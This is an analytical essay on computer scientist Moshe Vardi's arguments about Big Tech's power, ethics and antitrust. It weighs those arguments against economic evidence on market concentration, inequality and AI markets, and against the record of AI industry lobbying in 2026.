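# Moshe Vardi on the power of Big Tech and the case for antitrust action

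## Who is Moshe Vardi, and how did he come to criticise Big Tech?

Moshe Vardi is an Israeli computer scientist at Rice University in Houston, Texas, who argues that the largest technology companies have become too powerful and that law must curb them. He researches logic and automated reasoning, including methods for proving that hardware or software does what its designers intended. He shared the Gödel Prize in 2000 and won the Knuth Prize in 2021, both major awards in theoretical computer science. Many computer scientists outside his field know him through *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), their professional society. He became the magazine's editor-in-chief in 2008 and stepped down in 2017 to become a senior editor, according to its interview with him, *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*. He still writes a column there,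 most recently on the future of the profession, as Computational Complexity's *Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026) reported in July. In January 2019 Rice's provost announced an Initiative on Technology, Culture and Society, led by Vardi, for research, teaching and public outreach.

Vardi writes about markets and law as an outsider. "I am a computer scientist," he told Rice News when asked about the project described in *Vardi leading new initiative on technology, culture and society*, and he described his shock at learning that work he had thought purely good could also do harm. Asked about the returns on AI investment in *עתיד הבינה המלאכותית*, a Hebrew-language interview from October 2026, he told Avi Blizovsky (בליזובסקי, 2026) that he is no expert in business and relies partly on the financial press. He knows first-hand how the technology works and how his profession thinks, but his claims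 about competition and remedies need evidence from economists and courts.

### Concentration, antitrust and surveillance capitalism

"Big Tech" usually means Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Microsoft. Critics object both to the size of these companies and to how some of them make money. Different laws deal with these two complaints.

The complaint about size concerns market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of the sales or users in a market. A town's bread market has low concentration if ten bakeries sell equal amounts, and high concentration if one bakery sells nine loaves in every ten. The management scholar Patrick Barwise gives several reasons why technology markets tend to be highly concentrated. A digital product costs a lot to build and almost nothing to copy, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest cost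 per customer. A communications service also becomes more useful to each user as more people join it, so new users join the service that most people already use. Economists call this a network effect.

Antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, forbids firms to monopolise a market, collude with rivals or merge in ways that harm competition. Under US law, being big is not in itself an offence, but a dominant firm breaks the law if it gains or keeps its position by anticompetitive means, such as paying retailers to shut out a rival. A court can then impose a structural remedy, which changes what the company owns (for example, by forcing it to sell a business), or a conduct remedy, which changes what it may do (for example, by banning exclusive contracts).

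Surveillance capitalism is the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff's name for a business model that earns money by collecting and exploiting personal data. A company offers a free search engine or social network, records what people do on it, and uses software to build a profile of each user. Advertisers pay to have their advertisements matched to these profiles. The longer people stay on the service, the more advertising the company can sell. A small firm could also run this business, so breaking up a large company would not necessarily end the practice, which privacy law addresses more directly.

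### The column of January 2019

In *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, Vardi (2019) focused on the companies' business model rather than their size. The year before, the public had learned that Cambridge Analytica had collected personal data from millions of Facebook profiles without consent and used it for political purposes. *The Boston Globe* declared that computer science faced an ethics crisis. Universities hurried to launch ethics courses, and people discussed chief ethics officers for technology companies.

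Vardi doubted both the diagnosis and the cure. He wrote that advertising based on personal data is enormously profitable and that companies were unlikely to give it up over ethical qualms, even with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, publicly attacking the practice. He saw the problem with surveillance capitalism as its being "completely legal in many countries", and thought it unreasonable to expect a for-profit company to turn down lawful, lucrative business. If society finds that business offensive, he argued, it should outlaw it, much as governments made driving safer through public policy rather than ethics training for drivers. He still considered ethics relevant. Societies ban the trade in human organs because people find it repugnant, but they enforce the ban through law. He concluded that computing had "a public policy crisis".

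The industry usually replies that regulation stifles innovation. Vardi agreed that it does, and said regulation is meant to discourage the kinds of innovation that a society does not want, though it is imprecise and, if used carelessly, can discourage other kinds too. He also noted that the industry had used this slogan to lobby successfully against regulation for decades. He did not pursue the point, but it raises a problem for his remedy. If companies can block laws, a call for laws leaves out the hardest part, which is getting them passed.

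### From policy to conscience

Vardi later turned to the tech companies themselves, in *The winner-takes-all tech corporation* (Vardi, November 2019). At an online symposium on AI and society, he said that public policy had lagged behind technology and that society had given up. He told the audience that "tech corporations and the marketplace are doing the steering," the University of Utah reported.

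He had not yet changed his position on ethics. In the abstract of a talk he gave in March 2021 at DIMACS (2021), a research centre based at Rutgers University, he complained about "ethics washing", in which a company advertises its good intentions while, for example, selling surveillance technology to governments. He called the ethical lens "too narrow" for the real issue, which was how to deal with technology's effects on society.

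A year later, Vardi was criticising not only legislators and corporations but also the people who work for technology companies. On a podcast in March 2022, he said that people in computing think of themselves as the Rebels of *Star Wars*, but "We are The Empire." Gupta (2022), in *Episode 29*, also quotes him as saying that it takes moral obtuseness to work for a tobacco company and that the same is now true of some computer companies. That same month, Vardi surveyed technology companies' ethical pledges in *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*.

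*How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, Vardi's paper for a 2023 talk, is the clearest link between his 2019 position and his later one. In it he repeated that profits, not ethics, drive corporations, and newly concluded that "we should expect people to act ethically." He also wrote that surveillance capitalism is legal and profitable but that many people, "including me", believe it to be unethical, a judgement he had held back in 2019.

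By January 2024 Vardi's tone was angrier still. In *Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!*, he cited Amnesty International's charge that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. He also cited internal Facebook documents, leaked in 2021, according to which the company made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. He blamed a cult of efficiency in computing, which had also let "a very small number of mega corporations" dominate the industry, and asked all computing professionals to accept responsibility for this situation.

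### "I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis"

In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, published in December 2024, Vardi quoted his 2019 statement that public policy was the remedy. He still thought he had been right to ask for laws and regulation, but now thought he had been wrong to deny that computing had an ethics crisis.

Vardi said he had changed his mind first because of his own rising anxiety, which he traced through his columns of the previous five years. In them he had complained that humanity seemed to be serving technology instead of the other way round. He had argued that tech corporations "have become too powerful" and that it was necessary to curtail their power. He had also asked ACM to dedicate itself to the public good, called Big Tech's business models unethical, explained how technology adds to social polarisation, and accused computing of having blood on its hands. Yet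 he wrote that he had still not asked the obvious question of whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech.

Vardi took his test from ACM's Code of Ethics, under which computing professionals should reflect on the wider effects of their work and consistently support the public good. He did not think this demanded self-sacrifice, but he thought each worker had to balance their own interests with those of others. He quoted the Talmudic saying "If I am not for myself, who will be for me?" and its second half, which asks what a person is if he is only for himself.

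The public-good test is vaguer than it looks. In a long interview, *Let's Talk AI with Moshe Y. Vardi* (Vardi and Steffen, 2025), Vardi described the public good as the collective good of everyone. He said that nobody opposes it, that "the devil is in the details", and that societies need democratic institutions to work out what it requires. A single engineer has no such institution. For someone who works on a search engine that informs a billion people and also builds profiles of them, the phrase "the public good" is little help in deciding whether the work passes the test.

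Vardi agreed that the profit motive is not inherently opposed to the public good. As Adam Smith's image of the invisible hand suggests, people who pursue their own gain may serve society without meaning to. But Vardi rejected the belief that free markets always serve the public good, which would imply that any profitable product people freely use must be doing some good. His counterexample was climate change. A power company that burns coal keeps the revenue while everyone shares the damage, so its profit overstates the benefit. When theodp shared the column on the technology forum Slashdot, in *Is It Ethical To Work For Big Tech?*, one reader called this argument a straw man, saying that nobody claims markets always serve the public good and that economists treat climate change as a market failure. The reader has a point about economists, but the objection doesn't refute the modest claim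 Vardi needs, which is that profit doesn't prove public benefit.

Vardi's extreme case was tobacco, a legal industry that he expected most readers to agree is unethical to work for. Some Slashdot readers thought he was equating the two industries and protested that cigarettes slowly kill the people who buy them, whereas technology companies have also given the world cheap computers and the internet. That would be a fair reply to the 2022 podcast remark, but Vardi was more careful in the column. He used tobacco to show that a lawful job can still be wrong, and left open how close any technology company comes to that extreme.

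His other example was Uber under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick. Vardi relied on a 2023 *Wired* report that Uber had built up its following by subsidising rides with investors' money, while it skirted regulations, dismissed safety problems and tolerated widespread sexual harassment at work. Vardi wrote that many employees knew of the misconduct and carried on working there. It was not until 2022 that a whistleblower passed more than 124,000 company files to *The Guardian*. The example is vivid but does not quite fit his argument, because Uber is not one of the five companies usually called Big Tech, and much of what he held against it was evasion of existing rules. The hard question, which he had raised in 2019, is what to do about business that is harmful but legal.

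Vardi's answer to the question of whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech was "It depends." He did not say what it depends on, though the Uber passage suggests that what an employee knows matters. He also did not say whether a worker with doubts should resign, object from inside the company or go to the press.

Vardi locates the ethics crisis of the title in Big Tech's workers, who he believes by and large do not ask themselves such questions. He quoted the writer Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to understand a thing when one's salary depends on not understanding it. He offered no survey or other measure of what workers think, so it is unclear how many do not ask. Some support comes from his interview with Communications of the ACM, in which he recalled that someone came up to him after a talk on automation and jobs and told him to stop, because such talks would be bad for funding. But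 some workers do ask such questions. In his paper on the ethical technologist, he described protests by many Google employees in 2020 over the company's treatment of Timnit Gebru, one of its own researchers on AI ethics.

### Are the two positions consistent?

Vardi's calls for law and for ethics are mostly compatible, because he wants law to restrain corporations and ethics to guide the people who work in them. He has never abandoned his view that companies will not give up legal profits for the sake of conscience. When he spoke to Blizovsky (בליזובסקי) in 2026, he still distinguished a company's incentive to raise profits from society's choice of goals.

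In 2019 Vardi called it "misguided" to criticise internet companies for unethical business models, but by 2023 he was making that criticism himself.

Vardi also did not explain why an engineer should be more willing than an employer to turn down lawful and lucrative work. In 2019 he thought it unreasonable to expect a company to refuse such business, yet a job at one of these companies is lawful and lucrative too. His own comparison with driving makes the distinction harder to justify, because drivers are individuals, and he argued that ethics training had not been the solution for them. His best answer is probably that engineers belong to a profession with a code of conduct and can see inside the company, as the Uber whistleblower did, while legislators cannot.

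In his joint interview with Steffen, Vardi gave a warning that counts against his 2024 column. He said that industries like to present systemic problems as matters of personal choice because that is how they avoid regulation. For example, companies urge people to recycle plastic when it is almost impossible to avoid buying it. A technology company might likewise welcome a shift in the debate to the consciences of its staff. Vardi guards against this by continuing to call for laws, but neither column specifies which laws or mentions antitrust.

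## Do technology markets go to a single winner, and does that widen inequality?

### The column of November 2019

Ten months after he dismissed the ethics crisis, Vardi turned from the companies' business model to their size in his column *The Winner-Takes-All Tech Corporation* (Communications of the ACM, 2019). He noted that the five Big Tech companies were then the largest corporations in the United States, together worth over four trillion dollars, and that one company often dominated each segment of the industry. The imbalance has persisted. Harvard Kennedy School's *Robber barons are back. Here’s what we should do about it* compares seven technology companies to the railway and oil magnates of the nineteenth century. Those seven are worth more than a third of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. But stock market value is a poor measure of market concentration, because it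 reflects the profits investors expect, and a very valuable company may still face strong rivals in everything it sells.

Vardi attributed the dominance of large technology companies partly to two "laws". Metcalfe's Law holds that the effect of a communications network is proportional to the square of its number of users, so doubling the users quadruples the effect. Vardi applied it to Facebook, which then had more than 1.5 billion daily users. He explained the dominance of Google's search engine by the Virtuous Cycle of Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor who once ran Google's business in China. In this cycle, more data bring a company more users and profit, which bring more usage and more data. Vardi added, without saying whether he agreed, that "some claim" the two laws make technology companies natural monopolies, meaning that one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could.

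Vardi then wrote that his call for laws might have seemed radical in January, but by November it was conventional wisdom, and the open question was how to regulate. He called dominant corporations the biggest regulatory issue and cited the legal scholar Tim Wu, whose 2018 book *The Curse of Bigness* argues that the United States must enforce its antitrust laws against them. Vardi gave antitrust only that one sentence and didn't name any company to sue or merger to undo.

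Most of the page is about the purpose of corporations. Vardi wrote that American business had held since the 1980s, as dogma, that a company should put its shareholders ahead of its employees and customers. The Business Roundtable, an association of nearly 200 chief executives, had recently dropped that position and declared a duty to everyone with a stake in the company. Vardi reported that there were still doubts about whether corporations could regulate themselves. He quoted William Dalrymple, a historian writing about the East India Company, who said that states can regulate corporations but that corporations will resist with everything they have. Vardi argued that one resource they have is corporate personhood, the doctrine that corporations have legal rights like those of people. He linked it to a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that the government may not limit corporate funding of independent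 political broadcasts during elections. He ended by suggesting a constitutional amendment to define the rights and responsibilities of corporations.

The column therefore partly explains why the laws he wanted in January had not passed. But his remedy is a poor fit for the problem he describes. A constitutional amendment might reduce corporate money in politics, but it would not remove the advantage that 1.5 billion users give Facebook over a newcomer. Its supporters would also need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which is harder than passing the ordinary laws that corporations already block.

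### How a market tips

Vardi's two laws cover networks and data, but costs matter as well. Suppose a company spends $100 million writing a program that it can copy for almost nothing. With 100 million customers, it has to recover $1 from each, while a rival with an equally good program and 10 million customers has to recover $10. The economist Anton Korinek models how this can spread beyond the software industry. In his model, an ordinary competitive sector becomes a "superstar" sector when an entrepreneur pays a fixed cost to digitise some of its tasks and can then repeat them at no extra cost. His example is an online travel agency, which can displace tens of thousands of travel agents once it has programmed its website.

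Network effects can also work between two groups of customers. The British magazine Prospect describes how more buyers on Amazon attract more sellers, whose goods attract more buyers. Users who want to leave a service also face switching costs, since they may have to move their photographs, rebuild a list of contacts and learn a new layout.

These forces can protect a worse product. In an invented example, an old service is worth $10 to each user and a new one is worth $12. Each service is also worth an extra 10 cents to a user for every user it has. The old service has 100 users and the new one has 10, so the old one is worth $20 in total to each of its users and the new one $13.

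| Situation | Value of the old service to a user | Value of the new service to a user |
|---|---|---|
| 100 users on the old service, 10 on the new | $20 | $13 |
| All 110 users on the new service | – | $23 |
| Users of both services can reach each other | $21 | $23 |

Nobody wants to move alone, because that means giving up a service worth $20 for one worth about $13, even though everyone would be better off if they all moved together. The new service becomes worth more than the old one only after it has more than 45 of the 110 users, and it may go bankrupt before then. If the services interoperate, each user benefits from all 110 people on either service, and the new one wins on quality. But it is then worth only $2 more, so a user for whom moving takes $3 worth of effort would still stay.

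The 10 cents also illustrates Metcalfe's Law, under which a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. With 100 users, the network effect is worth $10 to each and $1,000 in total. With 200 users, it is worth $20 to each and $4,000 in total. Real networks probably grow in value more slowly, since most people care far more about reaching friends and colleagues than strangers.

### Hovenkamp's objection

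The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp denies in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021) that the large platforms are winner-takes-all businesses. He uses the term only for markets that end up with one seller, and finds little evidence that digital markets usually do. In his view, some digital markets favour a single firm more than others, as is true of markets in general.

Much depends on whether people can use several services at once, which economists call multi-homing. A passenger can keep both Uber and Lyft on a phone for free and take whichever car is cheaper or closer. In the illustration above, someone who can use both services for free keeps their contacts when they try the new one, so the newcomer can grow without persuading anybody to leave the old one. By contrast, most people carry only one phone, so manufacturers have to compete to be each buyer's single choice.

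Rivals can also survive by offering something different. Hovenkamp cites web-traffic figures from January 2021 in which Facebook had about 61% of US social media use, Pinterest 20% and Twitter 14%. He calls this a dominant firm with a competitive fringe. Amazon faces a further limit because it mostly sells physical goods that other shops sell too. In 2019, two-thirds of luggage buyers still bought their bags in a physical store.

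Leading technology companies have lost their position before. In 2007 commentators feared that MySpace had become a permanent monopoly in social networking, but by 2008 Facebook had overtaken it. In 2000, before Google overtook it, the search engine AltaVista had 18% of its market and Google had 7%.

Hovenkamp's most useful point is that a large network need not belong to one large company. The telephone system is a natural monopoly in the sense that one network connecting everybody is better than several separate ones, but many firms run it together because their customers can call each other. Metcalfe's Law explains why people gather on one network, but Vardi's argument also depends on the fact that Facebook alone owns its network.

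His critics can point to other cases. In 2010 several firms competed to supply mobile operating systems, and Google and Apple together had 39% of sales. By 2018 the two had the whole market, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Antitrust Spring*. Hovenkamp cites the contest between Apple and Android as an example of competition. Both descriptions are accurate, since a market can have more than one seller and still offer customers very little choice.

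The old upsets are also weaker evidence than they seem, because MySpace and AltaVista lost their leads while millions of people were still joining the internet and had not yet chosen a service. By contrast, the US government alleged in 2020 that Facebook had held over 60% of its market continuously since 2011. Microsoft still leads in operating systems for personal computers, and its power shrank mainly because other companies won the new markets for search and smartphones.

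Hovenkamp acknowledges that Google Search is the hardest case for him. Anyone can switch search engines in seconds, yet the government put Google's share at around 90%. He suspects that exclusionary practices are part of the reason. If Google were a natural monopoly, he argues, it would not need to pay Apple several billion dollars a year to be the default search engine on iPhones. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because rivals can compete even when a market has room for only one firm, and Google might be paying to stop Apple from replacing it with another company.

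Hovenkamp's objection weakens the case for antitrust less than it first appears to. Governments traditionally leave a natural monopoly whole and regulate its prices, as they do with electricity lines. If most platforms are not natural monopolies, competition can work, and courts have a reason to stop firms from suppressing it. So Vardi could drop the claim that technology markets have a single natural winner and still agree with Wu about enforcing the law.

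### Does concentration widen inequality?

Vardi did not mention income inequality in the November 2019 column. When he discusses it elsewhere, he mainly blames technology rather than monopoly. In his "Last Byte" interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that computing professionals "are the winners of this revolution", meaning the knowledge economy of the past 50 years, while working-class Americans have fallen behind. He described what economists call labour polarisation, in which jobs for highly skilled workers have multiplied, jobs in the middle have become scarcer, and people with few skills earn a minimum wage that, he said, has not changed in 50 years. The minimum wage claim is wrong as stated, because Congress raised the federal minimum several times between the 1970s and 2009, though inflation cancelled much of the gain.

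Vardi had made a similar argument as the magazine's editor-in-chief, in a column that drew on the labour economist David Autor. He explained that machines tend to make some workers' services more valuable, while middle-income wages have stagnated and the loss of middle-income jobs pushes down wages in lower-paid work. Autor expected the economy to adjust in the long run, but Vardi thought disruption more likely. In a later talk, ThinkND's *Soc(AI)ety Seminars, Part 3*, he traced America's political polarisation to two "tsunamis" of the past 40 years, technology and neoliberal economic policy. Neither argument involves the market share of any company.

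The case against concentration rests on a different measure, labour's share of income, the part of a country's income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of businesses and property. In the United States it fell from 65% in 1948 to 58% in 2016. Autor himself supplies some of the best-known evidence that large firms contributed. Axios' *How "superstar firms" contribute to rising inequality* (2017) reported that he and Lawrence Katz had concluded that the rise of "superstar firms" was one cause of the recent decline. They and three co-authors used US census data on firms from 1982 to 2012 and found that labour's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most.

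This mechanism can reduce labour's share of income without anyone taking a pay cut. In a hypothetical industry, ordinary firms pay 70 cents of every dollar of income in wages and one very productive firm pays 40 cents. If the productive firm grows from a fifth of the industry to half of it, labour's share drops from 64% to 55%. Shareholders collect the difference, and since the wealthy own most shares, inequality is likely to rise.

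Economists disagree about why the leading firms grew. Autor and Katz argue that it is mostly because they are better at what they do. Mordecai Kurz (2024) argues in *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy* that one or a few technologically dominant firms have monopolised each sector since the 1980s, at the expense of consumers, workers and growth. The disagreement matters for policy because, if the leading firms are simply more efficient, shrinking them could make an economy more equal but also poorer.

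Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon tested the superstar story in a 2019 study. They defined superstars in two ways, as the 20 US firms with the highest stock market value and as the top four by value in every industry. In about 60 years from 1960, the superstars' share of employment and their sales as a share of the economy had hardly changed. Their contribution to US labour productivity growth had fallen by 40% since 2000. These findings count against both the view that today's giants are unusually efficient and the view that they have taken over the economy. They don't directly contradict the census study, because one firm can come to dominate a single industry, such as internet search, and remain a small part of the whole economy.

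The main rival explanation is automation, which Vardi prefers. The economist Charalampidis calculated that automation accounts for over half of the fall in labour's share. The growing gap between workers' wages is closer to what Vardi describes, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attribute at least half of that growth to the adoption of technology, according to *Technology Is Increasing Job Inequality, Says MIT Professor*.

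One way to separate the two causes is to ask who received the money that workers lost. If machines had simply replaced people, payments for machines and other capital should have taken up a larger share of income. But the economist Simcha Barkai found in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020) that the shares of labour and capital both fell while US firms raised their prices further above their costs. The share going to pure profit rose, which points towards market power. However, the finding depends on an estimate of what a year's use of equipment costs, because firms own much of their equipment outright and don't pay a yearly bill for it.

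On this evidence, concentration has probably added to inequality, but less than technology has. The evidence is about industries in general, including retail and manufacturing, rather than the five companies Vardi wants to curb. If he is right that automation did most of the harm to working-class Americans, antitrust law will not undo that harm, because several competing software firms could automate a clerk's job as thoroughly as one dominant firm.

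### Does AI fit the pattern?

So far no AI company has pulled well ahead of the rest, although Vardi's two laws imply that one would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer leading models of similar ability. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. The cost of a given level of ability is also falling fast.

The forces that tip a market are weaker here, except for the cost of building the product. A chatbot does not become much more useful to someone when their neighbour uses it too, and customers can use several models at once. Rafael Kahan's June 2026 article for the Israeli news site Ynet, *פתאום היא נגד מונופולים* (קאהאן, 2026), describes a Microsoft service, Copilot Cowork, that lets customers choose between models, some much cheaper than others. Microsoft was also considering a low-cost model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose American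 competitors accuse it of copying their best systems. If the accusation is true, a leader's investment can help its rivals catch up, which is the opposite of Lee's cycle.

This could change, because an assistant that has years of someone's conversations and runs their email and calendar would be much harder to leave than a search engine.

The supply of computing power is more concentrated. Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips for training leading models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have the largest cloud businesses. Every answer an AI company provides takes up time on these chips, so it cannot serve more customers at almost no extra cost, as a company selling copies of a program can. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, describes a market in which "all roads lead to big tech" in the institute's *Is the AI Bubble Too Big to Fail*. Microsoft's chief executive,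 Satya Nadella, has complained about a handful of AI companies trying to control the world's knowledge, but Kahan pointed out that Microsoft itself had put billions into OpenAI.

Some firms that might compete in computing power are building it together. Stargate is a $500 billion joint venture whose main partners at its announcement were OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Fortune's *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle are collaborating to build Stargate* (2025) reported a Yale expert's view that the project violates antitrust law. Its partners could reply that no company wants to bear such a cost alone, and that an extra supplier of computing power gives customers more choice.

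Hovenkamp advises regulators to treat household electricity wires and power stations separately, because the wires are a natural monopoly but power stations can compete. The same approach is useful for AI. As of late 2026, competition between models is strong, so a regulator worried about concentration would do better to start with chips and data centres.

Whether AI widens inequality is a separate question. Acemoglu (2026), in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, argues that digital technology increased inequality over the past 40 years and that AI will do the same unless its development shifts from excessive automation to tools that help workers. Competition alone will not bring about that shift, because rival AI companies will sell employers whatever they want to buy, including software that replaces staff.

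## Does the power of large companies block accountability for AI and computing?

### The column of March 2022

Competition does not determine what companies use AI for, and Vardi took up this concern in *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*. He wrote that everyone in computing was promoting ethics. Technology companies had endorsed the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics, and Facebook had given millions of dollars for an AI ethics institute in Munich. ACM now required award nominators to attest that, to their knowledge, the candidate had never violated its Code of Ethics.

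Vardi contrasted these promises with internet companies' main use of AI, which was to sell advertising. The companies use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large amounts of data, to choose the advertisements and posts each user sees. He compared each piece of information a person shares to a grain that the company adds to a heap, and wrote that the company's influence on people builds up in the same way, through nudges too small to notice. His evidence was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which is weak support because nobody has shown that the firm's profiles changed an election result.

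Vardi considered this business legal but unethical, and wrote that it would be extremely difficult to argue that it supports the public good. He called bias in AI systems a serious issue, but thought it a bigger problem that "large and powerful corporations" use AI for a business that is arguably unethical. For example, a company whose software showed job advertisements to men more often than to women could correct that bias and still build profiles of everybody.

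A powerful company might avoid accountability for such a business by controlling what its own researchers publish, funding the bodies that set professional standards, or lobbying lawmakers. Vardi did not distinguish between these methods, and he has much better evidence for the first than for the other two.

### Research inside Google

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the risks and biases of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. According to Vardi, senior managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of all the Google authors, and many employees called this "unprecedented research censorship".

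Google gave a different account. Jeff Dean, head of its AI division, told colleagues the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", as MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. He also said the authors had submitted it to a conference before finishing Google's internal review, and that Gebru had threatened to leave unless the company met her demands. He wrote in an email quoted by VentureBeat that Google accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru replied that she had only asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and that Google had cut off her email before she got back.

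In the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), Gebru said that Google had fired her by email. Google had also objected to a message she sent to colleagues, which it considered inconsistent with what it expects of a manager. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces that message, in which she told them that writing more internal documents would achieve nothing and suggested looking for ways to pressure Google's leaders from outside.

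Two months later Google fired Margaret Mitchell, another leading researcher on the team. *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reports that the company told Axios she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, partly by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Vardi mentioned her firing but not the reason Google gave, and he also left out Dean's account of the Gebru case.

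Gebru and Google still disagree about whether she resigned. They agree that Google's managers decided whether its researchers could put the company's name to a paper criticising a technology it was developing, and this is the point that matters most for Vardi's argument. Employers have good reasons to check papers before publication, and Dean may have sincerely thought this one was poor, but Google had a commercial interest in how the paper was judged.

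Google did not prevent the paper from coming out in March 2021, and the dispute brought it far more readers than most research papers get. The greater damage to accountability may come from papers that other employees decided not to write, which outsiders cannot count.

### Google's money and ACM

Vardi then discussed his own professional society, ACM. After the two departures, ACM's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which covers research on the social effects of computing, suspended Google's sponsorship for 2021. The organisers said that Google's sponsorship would not be in the community's best interests. One of them, Michael Ekstrand, told Times Higher Education that the decision was a pause while the conference reconsidered its sponsorship policy.

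Apart from this, Vardi had seen practically no serious discussion within ACM of its relationship with such companies. His example was the Turing Award, ACM's highest honour. In 2014 Google agreed to provide all the prize money, which quadrupled to $1 million, according to *ACM's Turing Award Prize Raised to $1 Million* in Communications of the ACM. Google was still funding the prize in March 2026, when two founders of quantum cryptography won it (National Academy of Sciences, 2026). Jeff Dean, a Google executive, congratulated them on the company's behalf in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's announcement.

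Vardi showed that Google gives the money, but not that it gets anything improper in return. He cited no criticism ACM had suppressed and no award it had given or withheld to please Google. ACM's own magazine printed his column, and an ACM conference turned down Google's sponsorship. The silence he noticed could come from the funding, or from computer scientists preferring to talk about computer science. Refusing corporate money also has a downside. ACM FAccT explains in its *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* that sponsors help pay for the conference, which keeps it affordable for more people.

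At the end, Vardi asked whether nominators can honestly attest that a company's leaders have never violated the Code of Ethics if the company's business violates it. This question makes the conflict of interest clearer, because ACM might have to answer it about executives of the company that pays for its best-known prize. ACM would also have to decide who is responsible, which is difficult when hundreds of engineers each build a small part of an advertising system and managers set its goals. Vardi called for "difficult and nuanced conversations" but did not propose a rule.

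### Political power and lobbying

The 2022 column does not mention lobbying, but Vardi discussed corporate political power in his 2024 talk on technology and democracy, which ThinkND published. He recalled a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people tell a superintelligent machine to make paperclips and it turns the solar system into a paperclip factory. Vardi said the profit-maximising corporation is already such a machine. He also cited the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout, who argues that a monopoly's excessive power can distort democracy even if its service is free.

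Vardi considers control over what voters see to be part of this power. He asked what guarantee people have that Facebook will not help whichever candidate is better for its business. The question is fair, but he did not show that Facebook had ever done so.

He also objected to the contracts that people accept with a click when they start using a device or service. Corporate lawyers write them, hardly anyone reads them, and users sign away the right to hold the company liable. Elected legislatures normally write the laws, he said, but in the technology industry, companies write the rules themselves. He concluded, "Power and no liability is a dangerous combination." He went too far in saying that the companies have no liability, since a contract with a user does not stop a regulator from suing. Large technology companies had suffered major defeats in court by April 2026, according to Issue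 One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

Vardi's only evidence about lobbying was a 2022 *Guardian* headline, which reported that Uber had secretly lobbied governments. His claim that corporate power keeps laws from passing is therefore mostly an assertion, though public records now provide some of the missing evidence.

Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Issue One found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the same quarter. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech company.

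Newer companies are catching up. The watchdog POGO calculated in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the same quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. In Europe, Google, Apple and Amazon each have more meetings with EU officials than any single European company, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that Kitson (2026) described in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*.

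These figures measure the companies' efforts, but not how often they succeed. The companies also don't all want the same thing. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI. If most of them fail, that will not prove lobbyists blocked them, because most bills fail anyway.

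The congressional elections of November 2026 are a better test, because the spending and the results are public. The main spenders were super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give directly to candidates. The 2010 ruling that Vardi criticised in 2019 opened the way for them. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include two leading technology investors and the president of OpenAI. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

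In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was.

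So the companies and their backers spent money without getting the result they wanted, but they may still influence the law in ways that election results do not show. A candidate who knows that Leading the Future started with about $100 million may decide to keep quiet about AI, and no spending record would show it. Lobbyists can also work on the details of a bill that few voters will read.

### Who decides what AI is for?

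In his October 2026 interview with Blizovsky (בליזובסקי), Vardi applied his distinction between a company's profits and society's goals to AI. He wanted companies to say which problems they are trying to solve, instead of making general promises that AI will benefit everyone. He said he would vote "with twenty fingers" for curing cancer, as long as the cost and the environmental effect were justifiable.

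Cancer is an awkward example of the gap between profit and public benefit, because a company that cured it would make a fortune. The gap is wider for a disease that mostly affects poor countries, or for an app that keeps teenagers awake at night.

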